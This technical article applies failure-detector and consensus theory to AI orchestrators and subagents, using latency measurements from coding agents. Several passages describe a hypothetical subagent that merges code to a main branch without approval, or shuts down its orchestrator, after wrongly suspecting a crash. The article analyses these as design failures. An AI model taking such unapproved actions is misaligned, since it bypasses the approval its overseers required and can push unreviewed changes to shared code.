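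A coordinates the second round and needs preferences from two of the three. The orchestrator and A both adopted "wait" in round 1, while B still has its original proposal from round 0. Any two of the three include the orchestrator or A, so "wait" has the highest round number and A must pick it. B's mistake added a round but did not change the result.

The same reasoning works for a group of any size. Once a majority has adopted a value in the same round, every later coordinator hears from at least one member of that majority, and by induction it can only pick the same value. Freiling and colleagues call this locking the value, and it does not depend on the detector.

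The consensus algorithm needs the detector only to ensure that it terminates. Completeness ensures that no process waits forever for a crashed coordinator. Eventual weak accuracy ensures that there is eventually a correct process that nobody suspects. When that process becomes coordinator, everyone waits for its choice and accepts it. Chandra and Toueg report that a slightly modified version of the algorithm reached a decision within two rounds in most runs.

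### One orchestrator and one subagent

The algorithm is of little help to a single subagent with a single orchestrator. A majority of two is two, so each coordinator has to hear from both. If one has crashed, the other will not decide wrongly, but it will never decide at all, and a crash is the case for which it needed a detector.

Chandra and Toueg proved that no algorithm can guarantee consensus if half or more of the processes may crash, even with ◇P, the strongest eventual detector. With two processes, one crash is half of them. Suppose the orchestrator proposes "reject" and the subagent proposes "merge", and consider three runs.

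In run C, the subagent crashes at the start, and the orchestrator correctly suspects it. The orchestrator still has to decide and knows of only its own proposal, so it decides "reject".

In run D, the orchestrator crashes at the start, and by the same reasoning the subagent decides "merge".

In run E, neither crashes, but every message between them is delayed until both have decided. Each wrongly suspects the other. The orchestrator observes the same things as in run C, so it decides "reject", and the subagent observes the same things as in run D, so it decides "merge". Then the messages arrive, both suspicions disappear, and the detector never makes another mistake.

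The detector in run E was wrong twice and then right forever. This satisfies ◇P, which only requires the detector to be right permanently from some point on, but the two agents have already made opposite decisions.

An appendix to the 1996 paper gives the number of mistakes that can be tolerated. A process makes a mistake when it begins to suspect another that is still running, and the result assumes repentance, so known mistakes do not persist. If up to f of n processes may crash and f is at least half of n, consensus is possible with a detector that makes at most n − f mistakes in the whole run, and impossible if it may make more. For two processes, of which one may crash, the limit is one mistake. If both agents keep running and the detector makes only one mistake, at least one agent is never suspected, and one agent's decision can reach the other in time. A second mistake allows run E,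 and no heartbeat timeout guarantees at most one mistake.

Even this small allowance depends on a weak definition of consensus, in which only processes that never crash have to agree. Suppose the orchestrator decides "reject", tells a user so, and then crashes. The subagent may still decide "merge", because it is the only process left that the rule covers. That is unacceptable for a change to shared code. Uniform consensus, the stricter version, forbids any two processes from deciding differently, even if one of them crashes afterwards.

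### When any number of agents may crash

Delporte-Gallet, Fauconnier and Guerraoui proved in *A Realistic Look At Failure Detectors* that, among realistic detectors, only those in the perfect class are strong enough to solve uniform consensus when any number of processes can crash. They call a detector realistic if its output at any moment depends only on crashes that have already happened.

The original definition allows stranger detectors, such as the Marabout, which outputs from the start a list of all the processes that have crashed or ever will. Processes can then easily reach consensus by adopting the proposal of the lowest-numbered process not on the list. But nobody could build the Marabout, even on a network with perfectly known delays.

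The proof has two parts. First, no process can safely decide until it has heard, directly or through others, from every process that is still running. Suppose the orchestrator decides "reject" without having heard from a running subagent. Every other process might then crash. If all messages to the subagent are late, it has to decide alone, and it may choose "merge". A realistic detector cannot predict the crashes, so it cannot prevent this.

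Second, an algorithm with this property can serve as a perfect detector. The processes run it repeatedly, marking each message with the names of the processes whose messages led to it. If a decision arrives without the orchestrator's name, the orchestrator must have crashed, because otherwise the algorithm would have had to wait for the orchestrator's message.

That paper's formal model has more than three processes, but the argument involves only a process that decides and another it has not heard from, so it also applies to two processes. If a subagent could always reach a safe joint decision with its orchestrator, whichever of them crashed, it could also know for certain that the orchestrator had crashed. The two-run argument shows that this is impossible in an asynchronous system.

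*The Weakest Failure Detector for Message Passing Set-Agreement* (Delporte-Gallet, Fauconnier and Guerraoui, 2008) gives a later result that also covers the two-agent case. It considers n processes that must narrow their proposals to at most n − 1, which for two processes is consensus. The weakest detector for this task, called Loneliness, outputs only "true" or "false". At least one process must always get "false", and if only one process is correct, it must eventually get "true".

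For a subagent with one orchestrator, "true" means "you are alone". Suppose a realistic Loneliness detector output "true" to the subagent while the orchestrator was still running. If the subagent then crashed, the detector would eventually have to output "true" to the orchestrator as well. Neither agent would have received "false" throughout, which breaks the first condition. So with two agents, the detector can never output "true" to one before the other has crashed, which makes it as hard to build as a perfect detector.

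Larrea and colleagues proved that none of the four classes with permanent accuracy (P, Q, S and W) can exist in a system where delays have a bound but nobody knows what it is, even if only one process may crash. The true bound may be longer than any timeout the designer chooses.

### What sibling subagents add

Adding a second subagent makes consensus possible with a detector that is only eventually accurate, provided at most one of the three agents crashes. The other two are then still a majority. A fourth agent doesn't increase the number of crashes the group can tolerate, but a fifth increases it to two.

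In *Failure Detection Lower Bounds on Registers and Consensus*, Delporte-Gallet, Fauconnier and Guerraoui explain what the majority contributes. They consider systems where up to t of n processes may crash, and split the weakest realistic detector for consensus into two parts. The first part protects safety. It must eventually suspect every crashed process, and must never let a process wrongly suspect more than n − t − 1 running processes at a time. The second part, ◇S, provides liveness.

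With a majority of correct processes, the safety part needs no timing assumptions. If two of five processes may crash, each process can wait for messages from any three, counting its own, and suspect the other two. Both suspicions may be wrong, which is within the limit of 5 − 2 − 1 = 2. Timeouts are then needed only for progress. For an orchestrator with a single subagent, the limit is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so the safety part allows no false suspicions and is a perfect detector.

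A group of agents may not have a dependable majority. Agents that share a machine can all crash together. If they share an account with a model provider, one exhausted budget can stop them all, though this counts only as a delay if they later resume. A subagent that has delivered its report and exited counts as crashed because it no longer takes part. The algorithm also requires every process to have the full list of coordinators in advance, but a subagent whose context contains only its own task may have no information about other subagents.

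The agents also have to carry out the protocol. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 and 16 language-model agents to settle on a number, over a network without unpredictable delays, where no agent had a preference about the result. Even with no faulty members, larger groups agreed more slowly and less often, and mentioning in the prompt that some agents might be malicious made groups less likely to finish. The models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, were small, and the larger one did better, so stronger models may well do better still. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* suggests a more dependable remedy, which is to wrap a classical algorithm around the agents' answers. This restored agreement in groups where every agent could reach every other. A harness could run the rotating-coordinator algorithm in the same way and leave the model to choose only what to propose.

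Agreement among siblings is not permission, however. Consensus can settle on any proposed value. If both subagents propose "merge" while the orchestrator is silent, they may well agree to merge, but they still don't have the orchestrator's approval, which the task required. They could use consensus for decisions that are theirs to make, such as which of them writes the handover note.

Shared storage can take the place of a majority. Chandra and Toueg cite a result by Lo and Hadzilacos that processes communicating through shared memory can reach consensus with ◇W however many crash. Run E depends on each agent deciding without seeing any trace of the other. If each must write to a common record and read it before deciding, late messages cannot isolate them like this. An orchestrator and its one subagent might use a shared filesystem or a code repository for this record. The theory assumes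 that the storage always answers and that each read returns the latest write, so the result no longer applies if the storage fails.

A looser consistency requirement would also help. Dubois, Petit and colleagues compared services whose copies must always be consistent with those whose copies may differ for a while. Ω is sufficient for eventual consistency, whichever processes crash. Strong consistency also requires a quorum detector, which gives each process a set of processes such that any two sets overlap. An orchestrator and a subagent could therefore keep separate versions of a to-do list and reconcile them later without a majority, but they could not do the same with a merge that has already reached users.

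### A suspicion is only a hint

Chandra and Toueg want programs to treat a detector's output as an imperfect "hint". If the detector never notices a crash and keeps falsely suspecting every correct process, their consensus algorithm may never finish, but no two processes will decide differently. Designers should therefore ensure that a detector's errors can only delay the work or prevent it from finishing (a loss of liveness), never make the result wrong (a loss of safety). Freiling and colleagues call algorithms that tolerate a detector's mistakes in this way "indulgent".

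The rule also makes short timeouts practical. If a false suspicion adds only one round, the designer can set the timeout close to the usual delay. A system that shuts down whatever it suspects needs a longer timeout, close to the longest delay the designer expects.

One way to check whether a subagent follows the rule is to imagine what it would do with the worst possible detector, one that always suspects the orchestrator. If the subagent whose tests have passed is told to merge when it suspects that the orchestrator has crashed, it will always merge immediately, without approval. A 25-second timeout makes this less frequent, but the subagent breaks the rule whatever the timeout. If the orchestrator spends 26 seconds on a tool call and then sends "reject", the subagent has already merged the change into the main branch.

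The correctness of the merge would depend on the detector's accuracy, even if the orchestrator would nearly always have approved a change that passed its tests. The likelihood of approval affects how much harm to expect.

Waiting passes the check because a subagent that pauses whenever it suspects a crash merges nothing without approval, although with the worst detector it also gets nothing done. Saving the tested change and exiting passes too, if a late answer still counts. Chandra and Toueg insist that a falsely suspected process remain a full participant and that the others still deliver its messages. The saved note should therefore let whoever picks up the job apply a "merge" or a "reject" that arrives an hour later.

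Stopping as soon as a heartbeat is late can be unsafe. A subagent halfway through moving a database, for example, may leave it unusable, so it needs to finish or undo the move before stopping.

What counts as a wrong result depends on the task. A process in three-phase commit may abort if it times out before voting. Similarly, an orchestrator can state in the task that its subagent may merge a tested change after ten minutes of silence. If the subagent then wrongly suspects a crash and merges, the orchestrator has already accepted that result, but it can't reject the change if its message arrives late.

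## When a timeout can be trusted

If there are known limits on how long messages take and how long a running orchestrator can pause, a subagent that hears nothing for long enough can be certain that the orchestrator has crashed and isn't just slow.

Chandra and Toueg describe the extreme case, a completely synchronous system, in which all clocks agree, all processes take steps at the same rate and every message takes a fixed, known time. Timeouts in such a system provide a perfect failure detector. Real delays vary, but Larrea, Arevalo and Fernández (1999), in *Efficient Algorithms to Implement Unreliable Failure Detectors in Partially Synchronous Systems*, note that a designer can derive reliable timeouts from known upper bounds on delivery and processing times.

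### Calculating a safe timeout

Suppose the orchestrator's main loop should send a heartbeat every h seconds, a call can block the loop for at most w seconds, and a message takes at most d seconds to arrive. The longest possible gap between two heartbeats then arises as follows:

1. A heartbeat leaves at time 0 and arrives almost at once.
2. The next one is due at time h, but a call has just blocked the loop, so it leaves at h + w.
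3. It takes the full d seconds and arrives at h + w + d.

A running orchestrator cannot leave a longer gap, so h + w + d is the shortest safe timeout.

In the running example, h is 10 seconds. If the harness ends every call after 60 seconds and messages take at most 2, the safe timeout is 10 + 60 + 2 = 72 seconds. After a longer silence, the subagent waiting to merge its change knows that the orchestrator has crashed, because every history that fits its observations includes a crash. It detects a crash after at most 74 seconds, which is the timeout plus the 2 seconds the last heartbeat may have spent in transit. The 25-second limit used earlier would prove a crash only if the longest pause and the longest message delay added up to no more than 15 seconds.

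The calculation assumes that every heartbeat arrives. To tolerate one lost heartbeat, the designer has to add another h + w, which raises the timeout to 142 seconds. If the subagent's clock may run fast, the timeout has to be longer still. The subagent also has to check for heartbeats that arrived while it was busy with a tool call, or it may mistake its own pause for the orchestrator's.

If crashed orchestrators can restart, the subagent can conclude from the silence only that the orchestrator crashed at some time after its last heartbeat. The orchestrator may already be running again, with a new heartbeat on the way.

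A fast network does not make a timeout trustworthy if calls can take arbitrarily long. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) cites a proof that consensus cannot be guaranteed if either message delay or the relative speed of processes has no limit.

### Limits that nobody knows

Dwork and her colleagues studied systems that fall between fully synchronous and fully asynchronous. They write Δ for the longest time a message can take. Communication is partially synchronous if Δ exists but nobody knows its value, or if its value is known but holds only from some unknown moment, which they call the global stabilisation time. They define partial synchrony for process speeds in the same way.

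"Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony" explains the difference between synchronous and partially synchronous systems as a game between a protocol designer and an adversary. In a synchronous system, the adversary names Δ, the upper bound on message delay, and the designer then writes a protocol for it. If Δ is unknown, the designer writes the protocol first, and the adversary then chooses any Δ. If Δ holds only eventually, the designer knows its value, but the adversary chooses when it starts to hold.

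Dwork and colleagues reject the approach of guessing Δ and treating any process that sends or receives a slower message as faulty, because if the guess is too small, all the processes could soon count as faulty. The definition of consensus allows faulty processes to disagree.

Like a failure detector's guarantees, the limits have to hold only until the protocol finishes, but here the designer can calculate how long that takes. With N processes, one protocol for crashes takes at most 4(N + 1) rounds after stabilisation, provided a majority of the processes are running. An orchestrator and two subagents make three processes, so the maximum is 16 rounds.

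They also show that a protocol which solves consensus under eventual limits on delays can never produce conflicting decisions, even if delays never settle down. Any conflict would happen at a definite moment, and delays could settle down just afterwards, so the protocol would have failed in a run it was supposed to handle. Its safety therefore cannot depend on timing, although its ability to finish can.

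### Lengthening the timeout after each mistake

Chandra and Toueg combine the two kinds of uncertainty. They assume that limits exist, but that nobody knows their values or when they begin to hold. In their "is-alive" scheme, each process keeps a timeout for each other process, and lengthens that timeout by one tick of its clock whenever it receives a heartbeat from a process it had wrongly suspected.

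Suppose a subagent starts with a timeout of 25 seconds and adds 5 seconds each time it mistakes a slow orchestrator for a crashed one. The longest possible gap between heartbeats is 72 seconds, but the subagent doesn't know this. After nine mistakes the timeout is 70 seconds, so it can still make a tenth, which raises the timeout to 75 seconds and rules out any more. Doubling the timeout after each mistake would allow at most two mistakes, but the second would raise it to 100 seconds, so the subagent would take longer to detect a real crash.

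The general proof is similar. If a process kept making mistakes forever, its timeout would grow without limit and eventually exceed the longest gap between heartbeats. After that it could make no more mistakes, which is a contradiction. Before stabilisation there is time for only a finite number of mistakes. If the orchestrator crashes, its heartbeats stop, the timeout expires one last time and no later message cancels the suspicion. The algorithm therefore provides an eventually perfect detector.

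The subagent can never know that it has made its last mistake. Suppose it has gone a week without one, using a 75-second timeout. The longest gap between heartbeats over the whole run might be 72 seconds, in which case the subagent will never be wrong again. Or it might be 200 seconds, with the first gap of that length coming tomorrow. The subagent's observations so far are the same in both cases, so if the heartbeats stop tomorrow, 75 seconds of silence still won't prove that the orchestrator has crashed.

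The proof also doesn't limit how late the last mistake can come, which matters when a few delays are very long. A 14-hour wait counts as one mistake and adds only 5 seconds to the timeout. The subagent would have to make more than 10,000 mistakes to raise its timeout from 25 seconds to 14 hours, and it would almost certainly finish its task and exit first. Unless the harness saves the timeout, the next subagent starts again at 25 seconds.

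Many later detectors base the timeout on past heartbeats. *Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?* (Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini, 2026) catalogues 14 detectors and lists only two as proven to be eventually perfect. Such guarantees still require delays to become bounded eventually, even if nobody knows the bound.

### Do AI orchestrators have limits?

Gopinathan argues in *Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem* that agent systems are asynchronous, because an agent can put off reading a message and a tool call may never end. This suggests that their delays have no upper limit on which to base a timeout. A wait for human approval has no natural limit either.

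Harness designers can remove much of this uncertainty. In the Claude Code and Codex sessions analysed in *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), a message that a user sends while the agent is working reaches the model with the next tool result. If other agents' messages arrive the same way, the harness controls when the model receives them, and limiting how long each call can run also limits the delay. The model may still not answer a question it has received. Heartbeats avoid this problem if ordinary code in the harness sends them.

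The Model Context Protocol (2025), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools, recommends that software set a timeout for every request it sends. When the time runs out, the sender should cancel the request and stop waiting, which limits the orchestrator's pause even if the tool keeps running. The Model Context Protocol (2026) allows a progress report to restart the timeout but recommends a maximum that applies regardless. Without that maximum, a tool that kept reporting progress could block the orchestrator forever. These are recommendations, and developers can configure the timeout for each request, so a subagent cannot infer w from the protocol alone.

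According to Gosmar and colleagues, the Agent Status Protocol requires each agent to declare a heartbeat interval of 1 to 300 seconds. A server marks an agent unreachable after two and a half intervals without a heartbeat, which can be anywhere from 2.5 seconds to 12.5 minutes. The declared interval gives an observer h but not w, because the protocol makes limits on stalls and task length optional.

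Hosting platforms have default idle timeouts, which control how long the platform keeps an unused session, not how long a call can last. *Held While Waiting* (Sreenivasa, 2026) surveyed nine platforms and found a default of 15 minutes on both Amazon's AgentCore and Microsoft's Foundry hosted agents. An idle timeout can itself make an orchestrator go silent, by removing it when nobody has contacted it for a while. Another Amazon service, Lambda MicroVMs, can suspend an idle session and resume it later, and a suspended orchestrator sends no heartbeats even though it has not crashed.

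AgentCore and Foundry sessions also have a maximum lifetime. If the subagent knows when the orchestrator's session began and how long it can last, it can be certain that the session has ended once that time has passed. However, the subagent may have to wait hours, and a new session could still continue the work from saved state.

Moving the heartbeat out of the main loop would reduce w. *AGNT2* (2026), a design for blockchain infrastructure that agents would use to trade services, warns that normal model calls would look like crashes under a 3-second heartbeat limit. It proposes running a helper program beside each agent to answer heartbeats within milliseconds, even while the model is still running. If w were almost zero in the running example, the safe timeout would fall from 72 seconds to about 12, but silence would then prove only that the helper or its machine had stopped.

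A time limit on each call doesn't limit the total wait for a confirmation. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) traces the longest requests mainly to agents that make no progress but keep calling models and tools. Such an orchestrator might send every heartbeat on time and never confirm the merge. To guarantee an answer within a certain time, the harness would also have to limit the number of turns and decide what happens when the orchestrator reaches that limit.

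Some systems make timeouts trustworthy by shutting down any process that times out. Chandra and Toueg describe Isis, a toolkit for building distributed programs, which removes any process it suspects of crashing from all its groups, effectively making it crash. Applications never see a false suspicion, but every premature timeout removes a working process, so in 1996 Isis used a cautious timeout of more than 10 seconds. A supervisor program could treat orchestrators the same way. Letting a subagent do this would be risky, because it could mistakenly shut down the orchestrator that directs it.

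### Measured delays

Model calls usually take a few seconds. Sreenivasa measured 3,549 steps by agents using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in simulated customer-service conversations. The median wait for the model was about 2.7 seconds, and 90% of waits were between 1.7 and 6.5 seconds. Each extra token (a word or part of a word) in the answer added about 19 milliseconds, while longer conversations did not increase the wait. The typical answer was about 100 tokens long, but at the same rate a 1,000-token plan would take about 20 seconds, so an orchestrator might pause longest when writing detailed instructions.

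These figures do not transfer easily to other settings. In a separate test with a different model, location and date, Sreenivasa found a median of 4.2 seconds for answers of similar length. In an earlier five-day study, *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025), response times varied so much that larger models sometimes answered faster than smaller ones. Paying OpenAI for priority processing reduced both the delay and its variation.

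The rare long delays matter most for a timeout, and they are clearest in the data from Zhu and colleagues, who collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex for their daily work between September 2025 and June 2026.

| | Median | 90% are shorter than | 99% are shorter than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model call | 5.7 seconds | 22.2 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
| Tool call | 0.3 seconds | 13.6 seconds | 3.6 minutes |
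| Wait for the user's next message | 1.4 minutes | 20.6 minutes | 13.9 hours |

If an orchestrator like these sent heartbeats only between calls, a subagent using a 25-second timeout would often mistake a working orchestrator for a crashed one. Somewhat fewer than one in ten model calls last that long, and a user request involves about nine calls on average.

The 60-second cap on calls in the earlier calculation would make a 72-second timeout safe, but it would cut off more than 1% of model calls and about 4% of tool calls, which account for 85% of all the time spent on tools. Raising the cap to 3.6 minutes would raise the safe timeout to nearly four minutes. Even then, one tool call in a hundred would exceed the cap, and the average session contains about a hundred tool calls.

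The user waits in the table are gaps before a new message, not waits for permission to run a command. For Codex, Zhu and colleagues separately measured the time around each tool call when the tool was not running, which can include waiting for approval. The median was 0.13 seconds, and 99% of the delays were under 10 seconds. Most commands evidently did not wait long for a person, though an orchestrator with stricter permissions could wait much longer. The data come from the researchers' own use of coding agents, so other kinds of work may have different delays.

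*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) covers ten applications whose complete requests took from seconds to several hours. In half of them, most of the time went to work outside the language model, such as searching and running code, so a faster model would shorten only part of the silence.

Mieczkowski and colleagues measured the straggler gap, the difference between the slowest agent's time and the average. They gave 20 small programming tasks to teams of up to five agents. All the agents in a team used the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. In each round, the program running the experiment called all the agents at once.

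The median gap was 2.64 seconds when the researchers assigned tasks in advance and 1.42 seconds when the agents chose their own. With assigned tasks, the median was 3.91 seconds when half depended on one another and 1.73 seconds when nearly all were independent. The researchers suggest that agents choosing their own tasks could make up for slow teammates.

These gaps are a poor basis for a timeout because they measure how much longer the slowest agent took than the average, not how long it was silent, and a median provides little information about rare delays. Each answer was also limited to 8,192 tokens, and no agent had to wait for a person. The orchestrator was an ordinary program, so the experiment measured delays among the workers, not in an AI orchestrator.

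### A limit that usually holds

If 99.99% of heartbeats arrive within some limit, a timeout based on that limit will rarely be wrong, and systems all over the world depend on such timeouts. An engineer might therefore object that the impossibility results are only theoretical. Chandra and Toueg think timeouts work well enough in many practical systems, but they call assumptions about timing "at best, probabilistic" because unexpected workloads can cause delays.

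Even if 99.99% of the gaps between heartbeats are within the limit, an orchestrator that sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds sends 8,640 a day, so the subagent will wrongly suspect a crash nearly once a day.

A larger difficulty is that long delays tend to occur together. Gosmar and colleagues point out that agents depend on outside model providers, tools and budgets, any of which can fail or slow down while the agent is still running. When a provider has an outage, all the orchestrators that use it may stop sending messages at the same time.

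Suppose 1,000 orchestrators run on the same provider, each with a subagent monitoring its heartbeats. On an ordinary day, two of them crash and one running orchestrator exceeds the timeout, so two of the three suspicions are correct. Then the provider stops answering for ten minutes, and 600 running orchestrators exceed the timeout because they are stuck in model calls. If two others crash during the outage, only about one suspicion in 300 is correct.

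Over the whole year, fewer than one heartbeat gap in three million would exceed the timeout, but most of the false suspicions would occur in those ten minutes. If each subagent treated a timeout as permission to merge, 600 unapproved changes could reach shared code before anyone noticed the outage. If the subagents instead handed their jobs to new orchestrators, these would add to the load on a provider that was already failing.

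An outage that stalls the orchestrator may also stall a subagent that uses the same provider. An ordinary clock keeps running during the outage, so the subagent may resume to find that its timeout has expired. Chandra and Toueg suggest that a process could measure time by counting its own steps. Such a clock would stop whenever the subagent did. A harness could reduce the risk of a false timeout by excluding time when the subagent's own model calls were failing. If the orchestrator had crashed, the subagent would detect it later, but only by the excluded time.

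## Accrual detectors, which report a level of suspicion

A subagent that relies on a timeout trusts the orchestrator until the timeout expires, then suspects a crash. An accrual failure detector instead outputs a number that rises the longer the orchestrator is silent, and each program that reads the number sets its own threshold for suspicion. *The φ Accrual Failure Detector* (Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues, 2004) introduced the idea and a way to calculate the number from past heartbeats.

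Accrual detectors are meant to let many programs share one failure detection service, much as they share a clock synchronisation service. A yes-or-no detector makes this difficult because programs need different compromises between speed and accuracy. *Information Propagation on the ϕ Failure Detector*, by Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues, gives two examples. An interactive program has to notice a crash quickly or it will freeze, while a database program transfers several terabytes whenever it suspects a crash. If both read the same suspicion level, the interactive program can use a low threshold and the database program a high one. Several subagents could share a record of their orchestrator's heartbeats in the same way.

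*On Accrual Failure Detectors* (Défago, Urbán and colleagues, 2004) illustrates the idea with a master process that hands out jobs to workers and monitors them. For simplicity, it assumes that the master never crashes. A subagent is in the worker's position and needs to monitor the master. The calculation works in either direction, but a master has more uses for the result. In the paper's example, the master sends urgent jobs to the workers with the lowest suspicion levels. A subagent has only one orchestrator, so it can't use suspicion levels to choose between orchestrators.

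### The defining properties

Hayashibara and colleagues require four things of the suspicion level, which is never negative:

- **Asymptotic completeness:** if the monitored process crashes, the level tends to infinity.
- **Eventual monotony:** if the process crashes, there is a time after which the level only rises.
- **Upper bound:** the process is correct if and only if the level stays below some limit throughout an infinite run.
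- **Reset:** if the process is correct, the level keeps returning to zero.

Défago, Urbán and colleagues (2005) point out in *Definition and Specification of Accrual Failure Detectors* that the number of seconds since the last heartbeat is already a suspicion level of this kind. It grows forever after a crash. While the orchestrator is running, it never exceeds the longest gap between heartbeats, provided that delays eventually become bounded. Setting a threshold of 25 on this number is the same as using the 25-second timeout.

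The subagent cannot use the third property to tell a crash from a delay, because nobody knows what the limit is. The two-run argument still applies too, because the level depends only on what the subagent has observed. *On Accrual Failure Detectors* compares the difference between suspecting a crash and detecting one to the difference between believing and knowing. A higher level can justify a stronger belief that the orchestrator has crashed, but the subagent cannot know this at any level.

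Défago and colleagues proved in 2005 that an accrual detector is equivalent to an eventually perfect detector, meaning that each can be turned into the other. An eventually perfect detector may make mistakes at first but eventually stops making them.

To get a yes-or-no answer from a suspicion level, the subagent starts suspecting the orchestrator when the level passes a threshold, and raises the threshold to that level each time. It stops suspecting when the level falls or stays the same for more than a certain number of readings, and it increases that number each time too. If the orchestrator is running, the threshold eventually passes the unknown limit on the level, and false suspicions end. If the orchestrator has crashed, the level eventually passes any threshold, and the required number of readings eventually grows large enough that the subagent no longer mistakes a pause in the rise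 for a recovery.

To convert an ordinary detector into an accrual detector, the subagent adds a small fixed amount to the suspicion level at every reading while the ordinary detector suspects the orchestrator, and resets the level to zero when the suspicion ends. Neither this conversion nor the reverse needs further assumptions about timing, so the impossibility results apply to both kinds of detector. Hayashibara and colleagues state that no deterministic algorithm can provide an accrual detector in every asynchronous system. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) makes the same point about detectors now in use, whose suspicion scores still come from missing heartbeats and are just as ambiguous.

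The 2005 proof needed a stricter definition than the original one. Suppose the only requirement after a crash were that the level never falls and tends to infinity. An adversary controlling the level could then hold it still whenever the subagent suspects the orchestrator and raise it a little whenever the subagent trusts the orchestrator. If the subagent settles on suspicion, it is wrong, because the level then stays constant forever, which means that the orchestrator is running. If it settles on trust, it is also wrong, because the level grows forever, which means that the orchestrator has crashed. Défago and colleagues therefore require that after a crash the level eventually rises at least once in every Q readings, where Q is finite but need not be known to the subagent.

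They also proved that a lower threshold detects a crash at least as fast as a higher one, and that a higher threshold is at least as likely to trust a running process at a random moment. The higher threshold may still produce more separate mistakes, because a wavering suspicion level can cross it many times while staying above the lower one throughout. This doesn't happen if the level rises steadily during each silence and drops back to about zero at every heartbeat.

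### How to calculate φ

The φ detector measures a silence against the usual gaps between heartbeats. A subagent would calculate φ as follows:

1. It records the arrival time of each heartbeat in a sampling window of fixed size, for example the last 1,000 heartbeats. Each new arrival pushes out the oldest.
2. It calculates the mean μ and the variance σ² of the gaps between these arrivals. By keeping a running sum of the gaps and another of their squares, it avoids going through the whole window each time.
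3. It assumes that the gaps follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, with this mean and variance. The area under the curve to the right of t is the probability that a heartbeat arrives more than t seconds after the previous one:

   P_later(t) = (1 / (σ√(2π))) ∫ₜ^∞ e^(−(x − μ)² / (2σ²)) dx

4. It applies this to the time since the last heartbeat and takes the logarithm:

   φ = −log₁₀ P_later(t_now − t_last)

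The logarithm turns tiny probabilities into manageable numbers. φ is 1 if one gap in ten lasts longer than the present silence, 2 if one in a hundred does, and 3 if one in a thousand does. Hayashibara and colleagues conclude that a suspicion is wrong about 10% of the time with a threshold of 1, about 1% with a threshold of 2, and so on. These percentages are the chance that a running orchestrator would be silent for this long, which is different from the chance that a silent orchestrator is still running.

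In the running example, with a mean of 10 seconds and a standard deviation of 2 seconds, φ is about 1.6 after 14 seconds of silence, 2.9 after 16 seconds, and 6.5 after 20 seconds.

As long as the mean and variance stay the same, each threshold corresponds to a fixed timeout. Here a threshold of 8 corresponds to about 21 seconds. If the network became less regular and the standard deviation doubled to 4 seconds, the timeout for the same threshold would rise to about 32 seconds. This automatic adjustment is the detector's main advantage over a fixed timeout.

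If the bell curve were accurate, one gap in a thousand would exceed a threshold of 3, causing about nine false suspicions a day. A threshold of 8 would cause about one every 32 years.

Even then the mistakes would never end. A bell curve sets no maximum delay, so φ for a running orchestrator would eventually exceed any threshold, which would break the third property above. The paper on information propagation allows for this by assuming random delays that have no upper limit, known or unknown, but whose pattern eventually becomes stable. A subagent in such a system could make its mistakes rarer by raising its threshold after each one, but it would never stop making them.

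### What happens during a 90-second tool call

Suppose the orchestrator starts a test suite that takes 90 seconds, and its main loop sends no heartbeats until the suite finishes. At the end of the call, φ is about 349. According to the formula, a running orchestrator would leave a gap this long once in 10³⁴⁹ heartbeats, yet this one is running normally. (A program that computed P_later in ordinary double-precision arithmetic, by subtracting from 1 the probability of a shorter gap, would get zero, and φ would be infinite.)

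The 25-second timeout is wrong in the same way, but the very high value of φ might also persuade a subagent, or the person who configured it, that there was almost no doubt.

The detector's estimates do adjust afterwards, because the long gap enters the sampling window. Suppose one gap in a hundred lasts 90 seconds and the others are as regular as before. The mean rises to 10.8 seconds and the standard deviation to 8.2 seconds. The table compares φ before and after this change with the values that the true gap frequencies would give.

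| Silence | φ before any long gap | φ after refitting | φ from the true frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 seconds | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 16 seconds | 2.9 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| 20 seconds | 6.5 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 25 seconds | 13.5 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Just under 90 seconds | 349 | 21.6 | 2.0 |

After refitting, φ at 90 seconds is still about 21.6, which implies that fewer than one gap in 10²¹ lasts that long, when in fact one in a hundred does. The refitted detector is also too slow to react to shorter silences, because the fitted curve puts the share of gaps longer than 20 seconds at 13%, when it is only about 1%.

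The error comes from assuming a single bell curve. The orchestrator has two kinds of gap, ordinary ones of about 10 seconds and ones that contain a long call. The formula describes both with one mean and one standard deviation, so its curve is too wide for the first kind and too narrow for the second. More samples would not help if the mixture stayed the same.

Raising the threshold to 22 would give a timeout of about 91 seconds on the refitted curve, just long enough to tolerate the call. But the threshold would no longer reflect the chance of a mistake, and the designer could have set a timeout of 91 seconds directly.

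The example is mild compared with the longest tool calls that Zhu and colleagues recorded.

### A week of heartbeats from Switzerland to Japan

Hayashibara and colleagues tested the detector over an ordinary internet connection that ran mostly through the United States, between Lausanne in Switzerland and their institute in Japan. For exactly one week from 2 April 2004, the computer in Lausanne sent a heartbeat about every tenth of a second. About 0.4% of the 5,845,712 heartbeats were lost. Neither computer crashed, so every suspicion was false.

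The gaps between heartbeats had a standard deviation of 0.19 milliseconds when sent. On arrival, they had a mean of 103.9 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 104.1. Most of the lost heartbeats were lost in bursts, the longest of which contained 1,093 heartbeats and lasted about two minutes. The five longest bursts account for nearly half of the week's variance in arrival gaps. Rare long gaps therefore distorted the statistics here too, though the network caused them, not a busy sender.

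The researchers recorded the arrival times and replayed them to the detector with different thresholds. The rate of mistakes fell as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 2, because the detector then tolerated most heartbeats that were merely late. The next large improvement came only between 8 and 12, when a single lost heartbeat stopped triggering a suspicion. One lost heartbeat could be enough to cross a threshold of 8, which would have led to about one mistake in four months if the gaps between heartbeats had followed a bell curve.

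Nothing crashed, so the researchers had to estimate the detection time. They assumed the worst case, a crash immediately after a heartbeat, then converted each threshold into its equivalent timeout and added the average time a message took to arrive. The detection time increased sharply at thresholds beyond 10 or 11. In this range, a designer who wanted the detector to ignore single losses had to accept a much slower response to a crash.

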